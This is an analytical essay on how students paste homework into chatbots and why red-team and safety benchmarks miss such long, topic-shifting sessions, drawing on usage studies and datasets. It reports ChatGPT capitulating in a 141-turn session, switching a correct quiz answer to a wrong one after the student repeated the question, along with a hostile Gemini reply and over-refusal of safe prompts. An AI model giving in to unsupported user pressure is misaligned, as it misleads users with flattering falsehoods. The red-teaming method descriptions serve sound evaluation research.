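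A big advantage of collecting logs this way is that the students probably weren't trying to impress a researcher. The oldest messages date from December 2022, so the students probably wrote most of them before they had heard of the study. But the students chose whether to take part, and someone who had pasted a whole take-home exam into ChatGPT may have declined to share their logs for $10.

The 10,536 messages come from 1,631 chats, or about 6.5 per chat, and the average session took 13 minutes. We can't tell from these averages how many chats were long question runs. Students averaged 45 sessions each, with a standard deviation of 66, so a few students used ChatGPT far more than the rest and could have produced most of the long runs.

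### From raw messages to categories

Two researchers read 1,882 messages from the first 12 students and noted what each student was trying to get ChatGPT to do. They grouped their notes into categories, then sampled conversations from the other 24 students until they found no new categories. They then used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to label the entire dataset with the finished list, instructing it to give each message only one label.

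To check the model's labels, one of the researchers labeled 100 messages from each of the five main categories. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and got values from 0.75 to 0.91. That is good agreement, but the check didn't cover the narrower categories inside the main ones, such as multiple-choice questions.

| Main category | Labels | Share | Example |
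|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 3,655 | 33.4% | "what is a multiplexer" |
| Content generation | 3,061 | 28.0% | "write a function to free a linked list" |
| ChatGPT's response behavior | 2,411 | 22.1% | An apology for an earlier mistake |
| Student–ChatGPT interaction | 1,057 | 9.7% | "thats still wrong" |
| Language use | 749 | 6.9% | "another word for prowess" |

The labels add up to 10,933, roughly 400 more than the number of messages, and the third row describes ChatGPT's replies rather than what students wrote. Shares of the total are therefore approximate.

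### How many messages were quiz questions

Multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions were the largest group within content generation, at 30.8%. They made up about 940 messages, or 8.6% of all labels (11% excluding the labels for ChatGPT's replies). Ammari and colleagues note that students frequently left in the answer options and the words "Group of answer choices". Hardly anyone would type those words by hand; they are leftover text from a quiz page, like the "Question 15 options" in the Gemini conversation.

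The 11% category covers any closed question the student wanted answered, including ones the student typed. Questions that look pasted also turn up in other categories. "Which insect is not a disease vector?", with four options, is under medical information. "Provide two (2) examples of types of Holocaust denial" reads like an assignment sheet, but it is under example generation, and a logic problem that begins "Show your work to justify your answer" is under step-by-step solutions. The researchers sorted messages by what the student wanted done, regardless of where the words came from, so the 11% is not the share of pasted questions, which could easily be higher.

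Command-only turns are also scattered across categories. "Write that in simpler words" counts as a follow-up request, "make it shorter and more concise" as editing, and "summarize this in one sentence" as summarization. Follow-up requests made up 16% of students' interactions with ChatGPT, or about 170 messages, but some of those were questions rather than commands.

Counting rapid copy-paste sessions directly wouldn't be difficult, because every message has a timestamp. A researcher could search for messages containing leftover quiz text and then look for chats in which several of them arrive within a few minutes.

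The logs also contain homework that would interest a safety tester. One student asked for "a basic C code snippet to demonstrate the RowHammer attack", a way of corrupting a computer's memory by repeatedly reading nearby memory cells. This is a normal exercise in a security course, but out of context it looks like a request for attack code. The researchers labeled it as code writing, which makes requests like it hard to find. Refusals are just as hard to find because they share a label with every other case of ChatGPT stating a limit. The examples for that label include a request ChatGPT turned down as illegal, along with statements that it can't run code or look up current tax rates. The label covers about 770 replies, and we can't tell how many were refusals of dangerous requests.

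### Do students with quiz questions keep coming back?

Ammari and colleagues also looked for habits that predicted continued use. They fitted a Cox model, a standard method for studying the time until an event, in this case the week a student stopped using ChatGPT. The model gives each habit a hazard ratio, and a ratio below 1 means that students with more of the habit were less likely to stop in any given week. For multiple-choice and fill-in questions the ratio was 0.01 (*p* = 0.01), one of the lowest in the study.

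Taken literally, the result means that each step up in the habit cuts the risk of stopping by 99%, which is hard to believe. The model probably had too little data. It estimates the effects of 23 habits from only 34 students, while a common rule of thumb is to have about ten dropouts per habit, or 230. It also treats all 34 students as having stopped, even though each student's record ends with the last message in the upload, so a student who went back to ChatGPT after donating their chat history would still count as a dropout.

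The researchers' second model predicted how much a student would use ChatGPT in the following week, and multiple-choice questions were not among its top predictors. This result is weak evidence that students return to a tool that answers their quizzes, although it is plausible that they do.

### The 141-turn session

The longest conversation in the dataset ran for 141 turns on 8 and 9 October 2023. A student sent ChatGPT question after question about statistics and R, a programming language for data analysis. In one typical question, the student described a command that "a student in Data 101" had entered and asked whether that student was correct. According to Ammari and colleagues, the student was submitting faulty commands on purpose and recording ChatGPT's verdicts, so this wasn't ordinary homework. Apart from the student's constant objections, though, the conversation looks a lot like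 a question run.

Early on, the student asked a multiple-choice question about a null hypothesis, which in a statistical test is usually the assumption that there is no real difference. The correct answer was (b), that the two groups have the same mean. ChatGPT chose (b) at turns 15, 17, 18 and 19 (counting from zero), at least once right after the student insisted "its A". At turn 20 the student ordered it to say A, and ChatGPT politely refused.

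Then the student sent the original question again verbatim. ChatGPT apologized for the confusion and answered (a). Two turns later, it answered the same question with (b) again. At turn 29, the student wrote that this was wrong, that the answer was A, and that they would ask once more. ChatGPT apologized again and chose (a), which was its final answer. It had changed its answer three times, though the student had given it no new information about the problem.

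This is *capitulation*, giving up a correct answer because the user objects without offering new evidence. Oddly, ChatGPT resisted two direct objections but gave way when the student merely repeated the question. People who ask the same thing twice are usually unhappy with the first answer, and a model trained on human text may have picked up that pattern. Chance could also have played a part, which would fit the return to (b) at turn 23. Replaying the conversation up to turn 20, with and without the objections, would separate the two explanations.

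About a hundred turns later, the student used the same tactic on a command for reading a data file. ChatGPT had pointed out that the file name ended in ".cvs" instead of ".csv". The student replied "ur wrong", then insisted again that the command was right and told ChatGPT to give the correct answer next time, and finally sent the question again. ChatGPT did not change its answer.

ChatGPT gave in on the earlier question and held firm on the later one, so this session doesn't support the idea that a model becomes easier to sway as a chat gets longer. It isn't good evidence against the idea either, because the two questions are so different. To give in on the earlier one, ChatGPT only had to replace one letter with another that the student had supplied. To give in on the later one, it would have had to deny that ".csv" is the usual ending for such files, which it must have seen many times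 in training.

A model can also be consistently wrong. R can read a file whatever its name ends in, so the student's command would have worked if the file really had that odd name. At turn 119, ChatGPT had also rejected a command because the variable name began with a period, which R allows. The student correctly answered that it was fine, but ChatGPT mistook this correction for praise and said it was glad the information had helped.

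### Why a test with single questions would miss it

ChatGPT answered the question about the null hypothesis correctly and kept its answer through two objections. It gave the wrong answer only when the student repeated the question with the objections still in the conversation history. Testers who asked each question once, or added only one objection, would have missed the error. Starting a fresh chat for each attempt would have removed its likely cause.

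A safety benchmark wouldn't detect the problem even with the full history, because only a quiz point is at stake. The problem would be more serious if a user insisted on the wrong answer to the question about mixing household cleaners and got ChatGPT to agree.

Sometimes a model should change its answer when a user objects. In another chat, ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11. The student asked whether it should be 12.167, and ChatGPT corrected itself. A fair test has to include true objections as well as false ones, or the model that changes its answers least often will get the best score.

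Most students in these logs rarely objected. Frustration made up 10% of student–ChatGPT interaction and attempts to repair a misunderstanding made up 6%, together about 170 of more than 10,000 messages. A student who gets a wrong quiz answer may well say nothing, as in the Gemini conversation, and then the assistant can neither capitulate nor correct its answer.

It is unknown how often ChatGPT capitulated across all 36 students. Its replies include about 940 apologies, which are labeled the same way whether ChatGPT was fixing a mistake or, as at turn 30, making one. This also makes one of the study's main results harder to interpret. Apologies were the strongest predictor of heavier use in the following week, which Ammari and colleagues interpret as satisfaction at having the conversation repaired. They acknowledge that the count mixes useful apologies with empty ones, such as those in a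 91-turn debugging chat where ChatGPT apologized in 15 turns without ever producing working code. But some apologies may have pleased students because ChatGPT was agreeing with them.

In October 2023, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 or, for paying users, GPT-4. OpenAI has since replaced both. The session is still useful for designing a test, but only controlled experiments can show how often current models fail it.

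### Studies inside courses

Researchers who supply the chatbot can see what donated chat histories leave out, such as the quiz question on the student's screen. They also choose the task, which affects what students write.

In fall 2023, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (*Do Students Rely on AI?*, 2025) replaced the human study partners in a Johns Hopkins University program with GPT-4 for the first half hour of some sessions, while students worked on short quizzes. Jin, Chen and colleagues (*RelianceScope*, 2026) asked students in a web programming course to build a small to-do app in 20 minutes with a chatbot next to the code editor. Dange and Lopez (*Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education*, 2026) searched for misconceptions in the logs of a chatbot that was available for a whole semester in an online physics course at the University of Texas at Arlington.

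| Study | Data | Closest figure to a share of pasted questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ammari and colleagues | 36 students, 10,536 messages | Closed quiz questions: about 9% of all labels |
| Zheng and colleagues | 182 students, 315 conversations | Average similarity between prompt and quiz question: 0.50 |
| Jin and colleagues | 79 chat logs, 1,362 messages | Instructions pasted in and reply pasted out: 46 of 427 segments |
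| Dange and Lopez | About 1,500 messages after cleaning | None |

### Similar wording in the Johns Hopkins quizzes

The similarity score comes from a language model that compares the meaning of two texts and gives identical ones a 1. Zheng and colleagues conclude from the average of 0.50 that students generally paraphrased the quiz questions or asked their own. That is fair as a description of the average, but some students could still have pasted. The standard deviation of 0.23 lets us work out how many. For any set of scores with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the share that can equal 1 is at most

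*σ*² / (*σ*² + (1 − *μ*)²) = 0.053 / (0.053 + 0.25) ≈ 17%.

Perfect copies can therefore account for no more than about a sixth of the scores. The limit is a little higher for near copies, such as a pasted question with "explain" added at the end. The true figure could be close to zero.

This study would not have found runs of questions even if students had pasted everything, because each conversation covers only one quiz problem. Three questions pasted in a row would appear as three separate conversations. Students saw about three problems on average, and almost half of them used the chatbot for only one.

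GPT-4 gave factually wrong information in 17.8% of the conversations. In another 14.9%, it gave correct information that didn't address the student's question. One student, for instance, asked whether "this" could be solved with L'Hôpital's rule, a method for finding limits, but didn't paste in the problem.

Students were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice when their prompt was closer to the quiz question, and this similarity was the strongest predictor in the researchers' model. If this holds for pasted questions in general, students who paste are also the most likely to pass on a chatbot's mistake. However, the labels behind these results are rough. GPT-4o assigned them, and it agreed with human experts in a little over 85% of the cases they checked. In 17 of the 30 conversations where a student supposedly followed wrong advice, the student's final answer was right.

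### Copying in and copying out

Jin and colleagues come closest to counting pasted questions, because their system also recorded what students did with the replies. They divided the logs into 427 segments, each about one concept, and rated how much effort students put into asking for help and using it. In 46 segments (11%), students copied the task instructions into the chat and then pasted the chatbot's reply straight into the code editor.

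The share of segments with pasted instructions must be higher than that, since the 46 don't include students who pasted the instructions but wrote the code themselves, as one student did repeatedly. The study's headline figure, that students were passive on both sides in 44% of segments, is too broad to measure pasting, because it would also include a student who typed a request for the code to add an item to a list.

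The most common transition, which occurred 102 times, was from one fully passive segment to another. This pattern resembles a run of questions asked without stopping to think, although all the steps belonged to the same small app.

Several features of the study probably affected how much students pasted. The instructions came in six steps, which made them easy to paste one at a time. The task also counted toward the course grade, and the researchers told the chatbot not to give away all the answer code at once. They excluded 11 logs from students who had copied code from elsewhere, presumably from another chatbot. Those students may have been the most likely in the class to paste.

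### What the physics logs leave out

Dange and Lopez wanted messages with enough physics in them to reveal a misconception, so they removed the chatbot's replies, all duplicates and every message under 20 characters. This was sensible for their purpose, but it makes the cleaned data useless for studying question runs. The filter would remove "Add more", which has eight characters, and barely keep "put in paragraph form", which has 21. In the 141-turn session, it would have deleted the repeated null hypothesis question, and without the replies, nobody could have seen ChatGPT change its answer.

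The remaining messages don't look much like a quiz in any case. The largest group from September 2024, 130 of 344 messages, contains greetings and small talk such as "What's up fizzbot?". The researchers had designed the chatbot to resemble a fellow student, which may have encouraged this. But the group's most typical words are "the", "to", "and", "is" and "you", so a sorting program could easily have put unrelated messages there, which makes the group's size doubtful.

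The chatbot received at most 19 requests a day in the first half of the month, but 92 on the day of the first exam. If students ask many questions in quick succession, they probably do so on days like that, and a study that samples a quiet week would miss most of these sessions.

### The missing count

None of these four studies reports the share of turns that students pasted, the share that were command-only, or the number of question runs. Two other collections would be worth searching. McNichols, Ikram and Lan's StudyChat dataset (2025) contains students' dialogues with ChatGPT in an artificial intelligence course, and Alves and Cipriano (2024) analyzed logs from first-year computer science students in *"Give me the code"*. Jin and colleagues list StudyChat among projects that sort messages by content and intent. Such labels can identify a request for an answer, but a pasted question and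 a typed one can get the same label.

Comparing each message with the text of the assignment would be a better way to detect pasting. Jin and colleagues suggest using this comparison to spot passive requests automatically, and anyone could try it on their published chat logs. But even a perfect count would only describe one class doing one task. To find out how common question runs are among students in general, we need usage figures from the companies that run the chatbots.

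## Large counts of how people use assistants for schoolwork

Anthropic published the report *How University Students Use Claude* in April 2025. Its researchers started with about a million conversations from accounts with university email addresses and kept the 574,740 about academic work, all from an 18-day period.

They then sorted the conversations by how the user worked and what the user wanted. A conversation was "direct" if the user wanted an answer as quickly as possible, and "collaborative" if the user worked toward it with Claude. Within each group, the user wanted either to solve a problem or to produce something longer, such as an essay. Each of the four combinations made up between 23% and 29% of the total. The two direct categories together made up 47%, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*.

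Most question runs would probably count as direct problem solving. Anthropic's examples of worrying direct conversations include answering multiple-choice questions on machine learning and questions from an English language test. But the group also includes a student who asks what a derivative is and leaves after one reply, so its share, at most 29%, is much too high an estimate for question runs.

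It isn't a strict upper limit either, because Anthropic describes solving statistics homework with explanations as collaborative, so a student who pastes in ten problems and adds "explain" to each might count as collaborating. The Gemini conversation would also be hard to classify, since the student first had Gemini write essay answers and then moved on to a quiz.

### How Clio groups conversations

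Anthropic analyzed half a million chats with a tool called Clio instead of having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A Claude model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of what the user wanted, leaving out private details. The tool also records simple facts such as the number of turns.

Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then divides the summaries into groups. It starts with a chosen number of center points, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each group, gives the group a title, and arranges the groups under broader headings. Clio drops groups with too few users and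 deletes descriptions that still contain private information, so analysts normally see only what remains.

One example in the paper is a pasted question about the American colonists' complaints against England, ending in "(1 Point)". In Clio's summary, the user wants answers to multiple-choice questions about colonial history. The summary omits the point value, which was the best evidence of pasting. The conversation ends up in a group titled "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics", along with those of any teachers who were writing a quiz.

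Human reviewers judged 93% of the summaries of randomly chosen conversations to be accurate. The main problem was long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes left out some requests and usually kept the more harmful ones. This makes question runs harder to count, because many of them are long and cover several topics. If a student asks 39 questions about cells and vaccines and one about toxic gas, the summary might mention only the gas. A safety team might want that, but someone counting homework would miss the session.

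In another test, Clio sorted 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations into the right broad categories. However, the researchers generated each conversation from a single topic, so the test doesn't show how well Clio handles a student who changes worksheets halfway through.

Clio records the number of turns, so it could still have helped show how long conversations were. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published turn counts for its direct student conversations. A table of turns by category would at least have separated single questions from long sessions.

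### Who is missing from the student sample

The university email addresses ended in .edu or .ac.uk, which are mostly American and British. The sample therefore leaves out students who signed up with a personal address, school pupils, and most students in countries whose universities use other endings. University staff can also have these addresses. Downes, in *Anthropic Education Report*, suspects that the sample included a fair number of teachers, because some of the collaborative uses look like teaching tasks.

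The sample also leans heavily toward computer science. The field produced 36.8% of the conversations but only 5.4% of degrees, according to jeannebealaw's *How University Students Are (Really) Using Generative AI*. The Decoder gives 38.6% for the conversations, but the imbalance is large either way. Nursing or history courses with weekly online quizzes could produce many more question runs than programming courses, but they have little influence on the totals.

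The filter for academic work may also have removed some runs of pasted questions. In a later report on how educators use Claude, Anthropic noted that students often mention their coursework. Students who paste in questions tend not to, and a quiz question about household cleaners doesn't look like schoolwork unless its point value was copied along with it.

### Tutoring and teaching on ChatGPT

OpenAI's figures cover many more people. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied a representative sample of conversations from consumer ChatGPT. A model sorted nearly a million messages from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). It assigned each message to one of 24 topics, and 10.2% of messages were tutoring or teaching. ChatGPT received more than 260 million learning-related messages a day, and their share rose and fell with the school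 year.

The figures for Claude are similar, though they are shares of conversations instead of messages. Tamkin and colleagues found that educational use made up between 6% and 10% of a million Claude conversations in October 2024.

The 10.2% includes more than question runs, such as an explanation of fractions or a teacher preparing a lesson. It probably also misses parts of many question runs. "Which organelle produces most of a cell's ATP?" could count as a search for specific information, the most common topic. "Put in paragraph form" could count as editing text the user provided, which made up another 10.6%. The Gemini student's session would probably have been split across several topics, with only part of it counted as tutoring.

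The researchers classified each message separately but gave the model up to ten earlier messages as context, which is a sensible way to handle command-only turns. They didn't classify whole conversations because many people use ChatGPT in one ongoing chat that jumps between topics. Such a chat could include several question runs weeks apart, with recipes and travel plans in between.

The study excludes users who said they were under 18, so most high-school homework is missing. It also covers only the consumer version of ChatGPT, so it presumably leaves out questions from students using ChatGPT Edu, a separate version that universities have been able to buy since May 2024. Both gaps make the 10.2% harder to use as a measure of schoolwork.

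### Whether "add more" counts as iteration

In a more recent study, the AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) looked for eleven signs of skilled use in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. The most common, "iteration and refinement", appeared in 85.7%. Anthropic defines it as building on earlier exchanges to refine the work, instead of accepting the first response and moving on to a new task. The high percentage could be read as a sign that question runs are rare.

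By this definition, "add more" almost certainly counts as iteration, because the user wants a longer version instead of accepting the first response. The user doesn't need to have read the answer or have a particular improvement in mind, so the definition can cover both a student who needs five points' worth of text and a novelist revising a chapter.

A session in which a student pastes in forty questions and accepts every answer would be among the 1,406 conversations without iteration (14.3% of the sample), because each question is a new task. But the classifier gives a single yes or no for the whole conversation, so one "add more" among the forty questions could be enough to count the session as iterative. The Gemini student sent "add more" three times, so his session would probably count as good practice.

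The 14.3% therefore can't serve as an upper limit on question runs. The sample also contains only conversations with several exchanges, so it would miss a student who opens a new chat for every question. A screening step removed greetings, test messages and single-word exchanges.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* also reports that users clarified their goal before asking for help in 51.1% of the conversations and checked facts that mattered in 8.7%. In roughly half of these longer chats, Claude had to work without a clear statement of the goal. A safety test that always provides one would therefore differ from much ordinary use, not only from homework. Students can check an answer in a textbook without telling Claude, so the low rate of fact-checking is less worrying than it looks.

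Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot program in which outside researchers used Claude's usage data to answer their own questions. They found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim. Someone who pastes in a quiz question arguably sets the direction too, and a multiple-choice answer leaves little to adapt.

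### Two public collections of conversations

Outsiders can't read the chats behind any of these company figures, but two large collections of chats from the early days of chatbots are public, and several later studies of chatbot use have relied on them.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected a million conversations from a free website where visitors could try 25 models or compare two side by side. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to people who agreed to have their chats published. Neither service required an account.

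| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Average turns | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Published share of homework | None | None |
| Typical users | Hobbyists and researchers testing models | People in IT, Reddit users, people who wanted anonymity |
| Unusual content | Attempts to test the models' limits, batches of scripted prompts | Requests for image-generator prompts, sexual content |
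| Ways to link one user's chats | Very limited | Time of each message and a coded IP address |

Zhao and colleagues sorted a sample of 1,000 English WildChat conversations by task, based on the first message of each. Writing assistance made up 61.9%, factual questions 6.3% and mathematical reasoning 6.1%. They had no category for homework, so a history quiz would fall under factual questions and an essay assignment under writing, alongside requests unrelated to school.

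The conversations include homework. To illustrate how often people change topics, Zhao and colleagues quote a user who asked whether a Chinese phrase was a compliment, then told the chatbot it was a professional math teacher and gave it an equation of a circle to rewrite. The request includes "(show your solution)", which sounds like wording from a worksheet. The exchange shows, on a small scale, the topic changes in a question run.

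LMSYS-Chat-1M is less suitable for finding students. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset's conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. For their topic analysis, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues removed all messages shorter than 32 characters, which excluded "add more" and "put in paragraph form". Two of their 20 topic groups contained many near-identical prompts, which they suspect came from scripts. A simple search for questions in quick succession might well find those scripts instead of students.

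These collections are still a decent source of everyday questions, and researchers have used LMSYS-Chat-1M to measure how far safety benchmarks differ from such questions. But the collections can't show what share of today's users paste in homework, because a student in 2026 opens ChatGPT or Gemini on a phone and has no reason to visit a research demo.

### How common question runs are

Nobody has published a count of question runs. Based on the available figures, chats that contain a long run probably make up no more than a few percent of all conversations, though long runs could be far more common among students.

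WildChat provides the best figures on conversation length. About 41% of its conversations have more than one turn, and only 3.7% have more than ten. If a question run must have more than ten turns in one chat, at most 3.7% of WildChat conversations are question runs. If schoolwork accounted for a tenth of these long chats, roughly its share of ChatGPT messages, about 0.4% of conversations would be question runs. That is a guess based on two different groups of users, and students with long worksheets may be overrepresented among long chats.

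As with Bing, long chats make up a larger share of turns than of conversations. Every one of those long chats has at least 11 turns, and the average for the collection is 2.52, so they must account for at least

0.037 × 11 / 2.52 ≈ 16%

of all turns. A failure that depends on a long history could therefore affect a larger part of the chatbot's output than the 3.7% suggests.

Even if only 1% of ChatGPT's 260 million daily learning messages belonged to runs of 40 questions, there would be 65,000 such runs a day, and a failure that occurred in one run out of a million would happen about every two weeks. The 1% is an invented figure, used here for illustration.

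But even a perfect count of homework messages wouldn't be a count of question runs. Three invented students who each send 20 messages about schoolwork show why:

| What the student does | Conversations | Messages | Question run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes 20 quiz questions into one chat | 1 | 20 | Yes |
| Pastes each of the 20 questions into a new chat | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Discusses one essay at length | 1 | 20 | No |

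OpenAI's method would count 20 messages for each student. Anthropic's would count 20 conversations for the student who keeps opening new chats and one for each of the others. Neither method can distinguish the essay from the quiz without using the wording and order of the messages.

It matters a lot for safety testing whether people more often ask a run of questions in one chat or open a new chat for each, because 20 questions in 20 new chats normally reach the model as 20 unrelated prompts. Single-turn benchmarks already test that format, though usually with different questions.

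### What a direct count would need

A direct count would have to start from sessions instead of chats. A researcher could group consecutive messages from one account sent less than, say, five minutes apart, even across chats, and then count the sessions that are mostly pasted questions or command-only turns. Since there is no agreed minimum session length, it would be best to publish results for several, such as 5, 10 and 20 turns.

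Of the two public collections, only WildChat lets researchers follow users over time. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that WildChat's coded IP addresses make this possible, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has limited metadata. A researcher could start by using *WildVis* (2024), a free tool for searching both collections, to look for text left over from copied quizzes, such as "(1 point)" or "Group of answer choices".

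Linking the chats is harder. Zhao and colleagues saw some users' IP addresses change in the middle of a conversation, which would split one run of questions into two. A whole class on a school network might share an address, which would make thirty students with a few questions each look like one student with many. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) tried linking users in a larger, newer version of WildChat, and after filtering had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, or 1.4 per address, compared with about five in the original collection. The study treats its results about individuals with caution because of this linking method. The later data also have huge spikes in activity that don't look like normal conversation, so it uses only conversations from before September 2024.

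Companies can avoid most of this because they know which account sent each message. Anthropic already links Clio's results to individual accounts when it investigates abuse, and only a few authorized staff have access. It has also sampled both conversations and replies at random. Sampling conversations would show what share of chats involve question runs, while sampling replies would give more weight to long chats.

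The sample wouldn't have to be enormous. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

sessions. If question runs were 1% of sessions and we wanted to be within a tenth of a percentage point, this would be about 38,000. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each. Question runs are longer, but even at ten times the price the cost would be trivial for an AI company.

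Classifier errors would be a bigger problem than sample size. If 1% of sessions were question runs and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of all other sessions, about half of its flags would be false alarms. Somebody would have to read a few hundred flagged sessions, and some unflagged ones, to correct the estimate. Testing the classifier on WildChat first would avoid reading private chats at that stage, but it would still need a final check on current student conversations. The sample should also include exam weeks.

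Anthropic's pilot program could let outsiders get such a count. According to the terms Anthropic published, the researchers received only aggregated results and never saw raw conversations. Those terms would allow a table showing the share of sessions, users and turns that belong to question runs of each length.

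## How red-team transcripts differ from homework sessions

Nobody has counted runs of pasted questions, but many of the safety tests to compare them with are public. The best documented is a collection of 38,961 attempts by paid testers to get harmful replies out of AI assistants, which Anthropic released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Some current safety rankings still include a test based on the collection.

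### Anthropic's 2022 collection

The testers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Their job was to "make the AI behave badly" and get it to say offensive and harmful things. Each tester briefly described their plan, then had a conversation with the assistant on a single topic. At every turn the tester saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. Seeing two replies doubled the chances of finding a bad one, and the pairs were useful for training a model that scores harmlessness.

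Ganguli and colleagues asked for four turns per conversation. Most conversations had one to four turns, and some lasted longer. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a task of five conversations. A full task therefore came to about 20 turns, as many as the Gemini homework chat, but the assistant started afresh with each conversation.

At the end, the testers rated their own success from 0 to 4. By these ratings they succeeded about 35% of the time, but reviewers often disagreed. Three reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations, and agreement among them and the tester, measured by Fleiss's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

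About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some of them reused a fill-in-the-blank sentence and changed a word or two each time, because they earned more by finishing more tasks. These conversations resemble hurried homework sessions, except that the workers wanted a bad answer.

The researchers collected 17,739 of the attacks on a single model to get training data for the harmlessness scorer. They weren't studying how assistants behave in ordinary use. They also acknowledge that some types of attack are missing. None of the crowdworkers tried to get harmful code, for example, and Anthropic's staff found successful types of attack that the collection doesn't contain.

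### How researchers build tests now

Red-team tests still mostly use single prompts. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-team collections, and 19 of them focused on single-turn tests. Fifteen were PhD students and three worked in industry, so we can't assume that companies test in the same proportions.

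Twenty of the 22 people thought of red teaming as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts for many different attacks that work. Such a search would not include worksheet questions. One of the three people who studied longer conversations was looking for assistants that contradict themselves from one turn to the next, which is closer to the 141-turn statistics session.

Language models now write many of the test prompts. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates new prompts for each version of the benchmark so that models can't have memorized them. For the safety part, a model is given a category of harm, some older test prompts and reports of real AI incidents, and writes new requests that a safe model should refuse. Each request has to be self-contained and test a specific guardrail. It also has to be one to three sentences long and under 500 characters because,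 according to the instructions, "Real users type concise requests, not essays".

That is true of many users, but the student in the Gemini conversation opened with an essay question and three paragraphs, which almost certainly exceeded 500 characters. His "add more" was short enough, but it wasn't self-contained.

The next step makes ordinary questions even less likely to appear. Several models answer each candidate prompt, and the researchers calculate the share *p* of models that reply safely. A prompt's separability, meaning how well it distinguishes between models, is

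*p*(1 − *p*).

Separability, which has the largest weight in choosing the final prompts, is highest, at 0.25, when half the models reply safely, and zero when they all do. A quiz question about cells would score zero. A question that makes one model insult the user once in a million attempts would almost certainly score zero too, because all the trial replies would be polite. Deniz and colleagues kept 1,768 of 4,656 safety prompts. Their method is sensible for ranking models, since a prompt that every model handles safely doesn't help to distinguish them.

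Multi-turn tests have become larger, but many still use short conversations. *SafeDream* (2026) uses 30,695 attack conversations that average around five turns. For each attack, the researchers had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same topic and of similar length, so even the harmless examples stay on one subject.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) includes artificial attacks of up to 32 turns, 8,182 safe conversations drawn partly from WildChat, and harmless conversations that change topic. The safe and harmless conversations show how often an attack detector raises a false alarm. But such a detector is designed to detect users with bad intentions. In a collection sorted by the user's intent, the Gemini homework chat would count as safe, whatever Gemini wrote in its last reply.

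### The two kinds of session side by side

| | Red-team conversation, 2022 collection | Homework question run |
|---|---|---|
| User's aim | Get a harmful reply | Get an answer to hand in |
| Where the text comes from | The tester writes it, sometimes from a template | Worksheets, quiz pages, earlier chatbot answers |
| Number of turns | Mostly 1 to 4 | 20 in the Gemini chat, with no agreed minimum |
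| Continuity of topic | One topic | Changes with the questions |
| Reaction to a bad answer | Chooses the worse of two replies | Often none |
| When the session ends | After about four turns, with a rating | When the questions run out |
| What counts as failure | The assistant said something bad | A wrong, insulting or dangerous answer, or a needless refusal |

Red-team testers and homework users have different aims. The 2022 testers wanted offensive replies, so they would have recorded an insult. But they weren't asking quiz questions, so they couldn't find out how often an assistant insults someone who only wants a quiz answer.

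People who write their own test prompts leave out the clutter of a quiz page. If the stray "Listen" or a trailing space contributed to Gemini's hostile reply, testing with clean prompts would have missed the problem. Pasted questions can also contain alarming words for innocent reasons, as in a quiz on elder abuse or drug use. *Defensive M2S* (2026) cites XSTest, a 2024 collection showing that models refuse some safe prompts because the wording resembles that of harmful ones. Gemini answered the student's earlier questions about abuse, but refusing them all would not have worsened a red-team score.

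Most of the 2022 conversations ended by the fourth turn, so they provide almost no evidence about failures that need a long history. An assistant might, for example, become careless after twenty quick answers. Some newer tests last twenty turns or more, but if the user has spent the first nineteen working toward a harmful request, a bad reply on the twentieth is little evidence of how the assistant would behave in a homework session.

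*Continuity of topic.* A conversation about one topic gives the assistant little opportunity to confuse unrelated questions, and Microsoft gave such confusion as one explanation for Bing's trouble. Testers also can't use it to learn whether a model becomes more willing to answer a question about toxic gas after a dozen harmless questions about something else.

*Reaction to a bad answer.* The crowdworkers had to compare two replies at every turn, while a student may copy an answer without reading it. When Gemini chose the wrong description of psychological abuse, the student moved on. A red-team tester probably wouldn't have recorded this mistake either, because the answer was wrong but not offensive. A wrong answer can be dangerous even when there is no harmful request or language to detect, for example if an assistant politely tells a student that two household cleaners are safe to mix when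 they aren't.

Ganguli and colleagues were also unsure whether their crowdworkers had the expertise to judge replies about weapons or chemistry. Some replies that looked dangerous may have been useless.

A tester who stops after four turns rarely learns what happens after a bad reply. In a homework session, the student may paste in another ten questions, and the assistant could correct the mistake, ignore it or repeat it. A score for the bad reply alone doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

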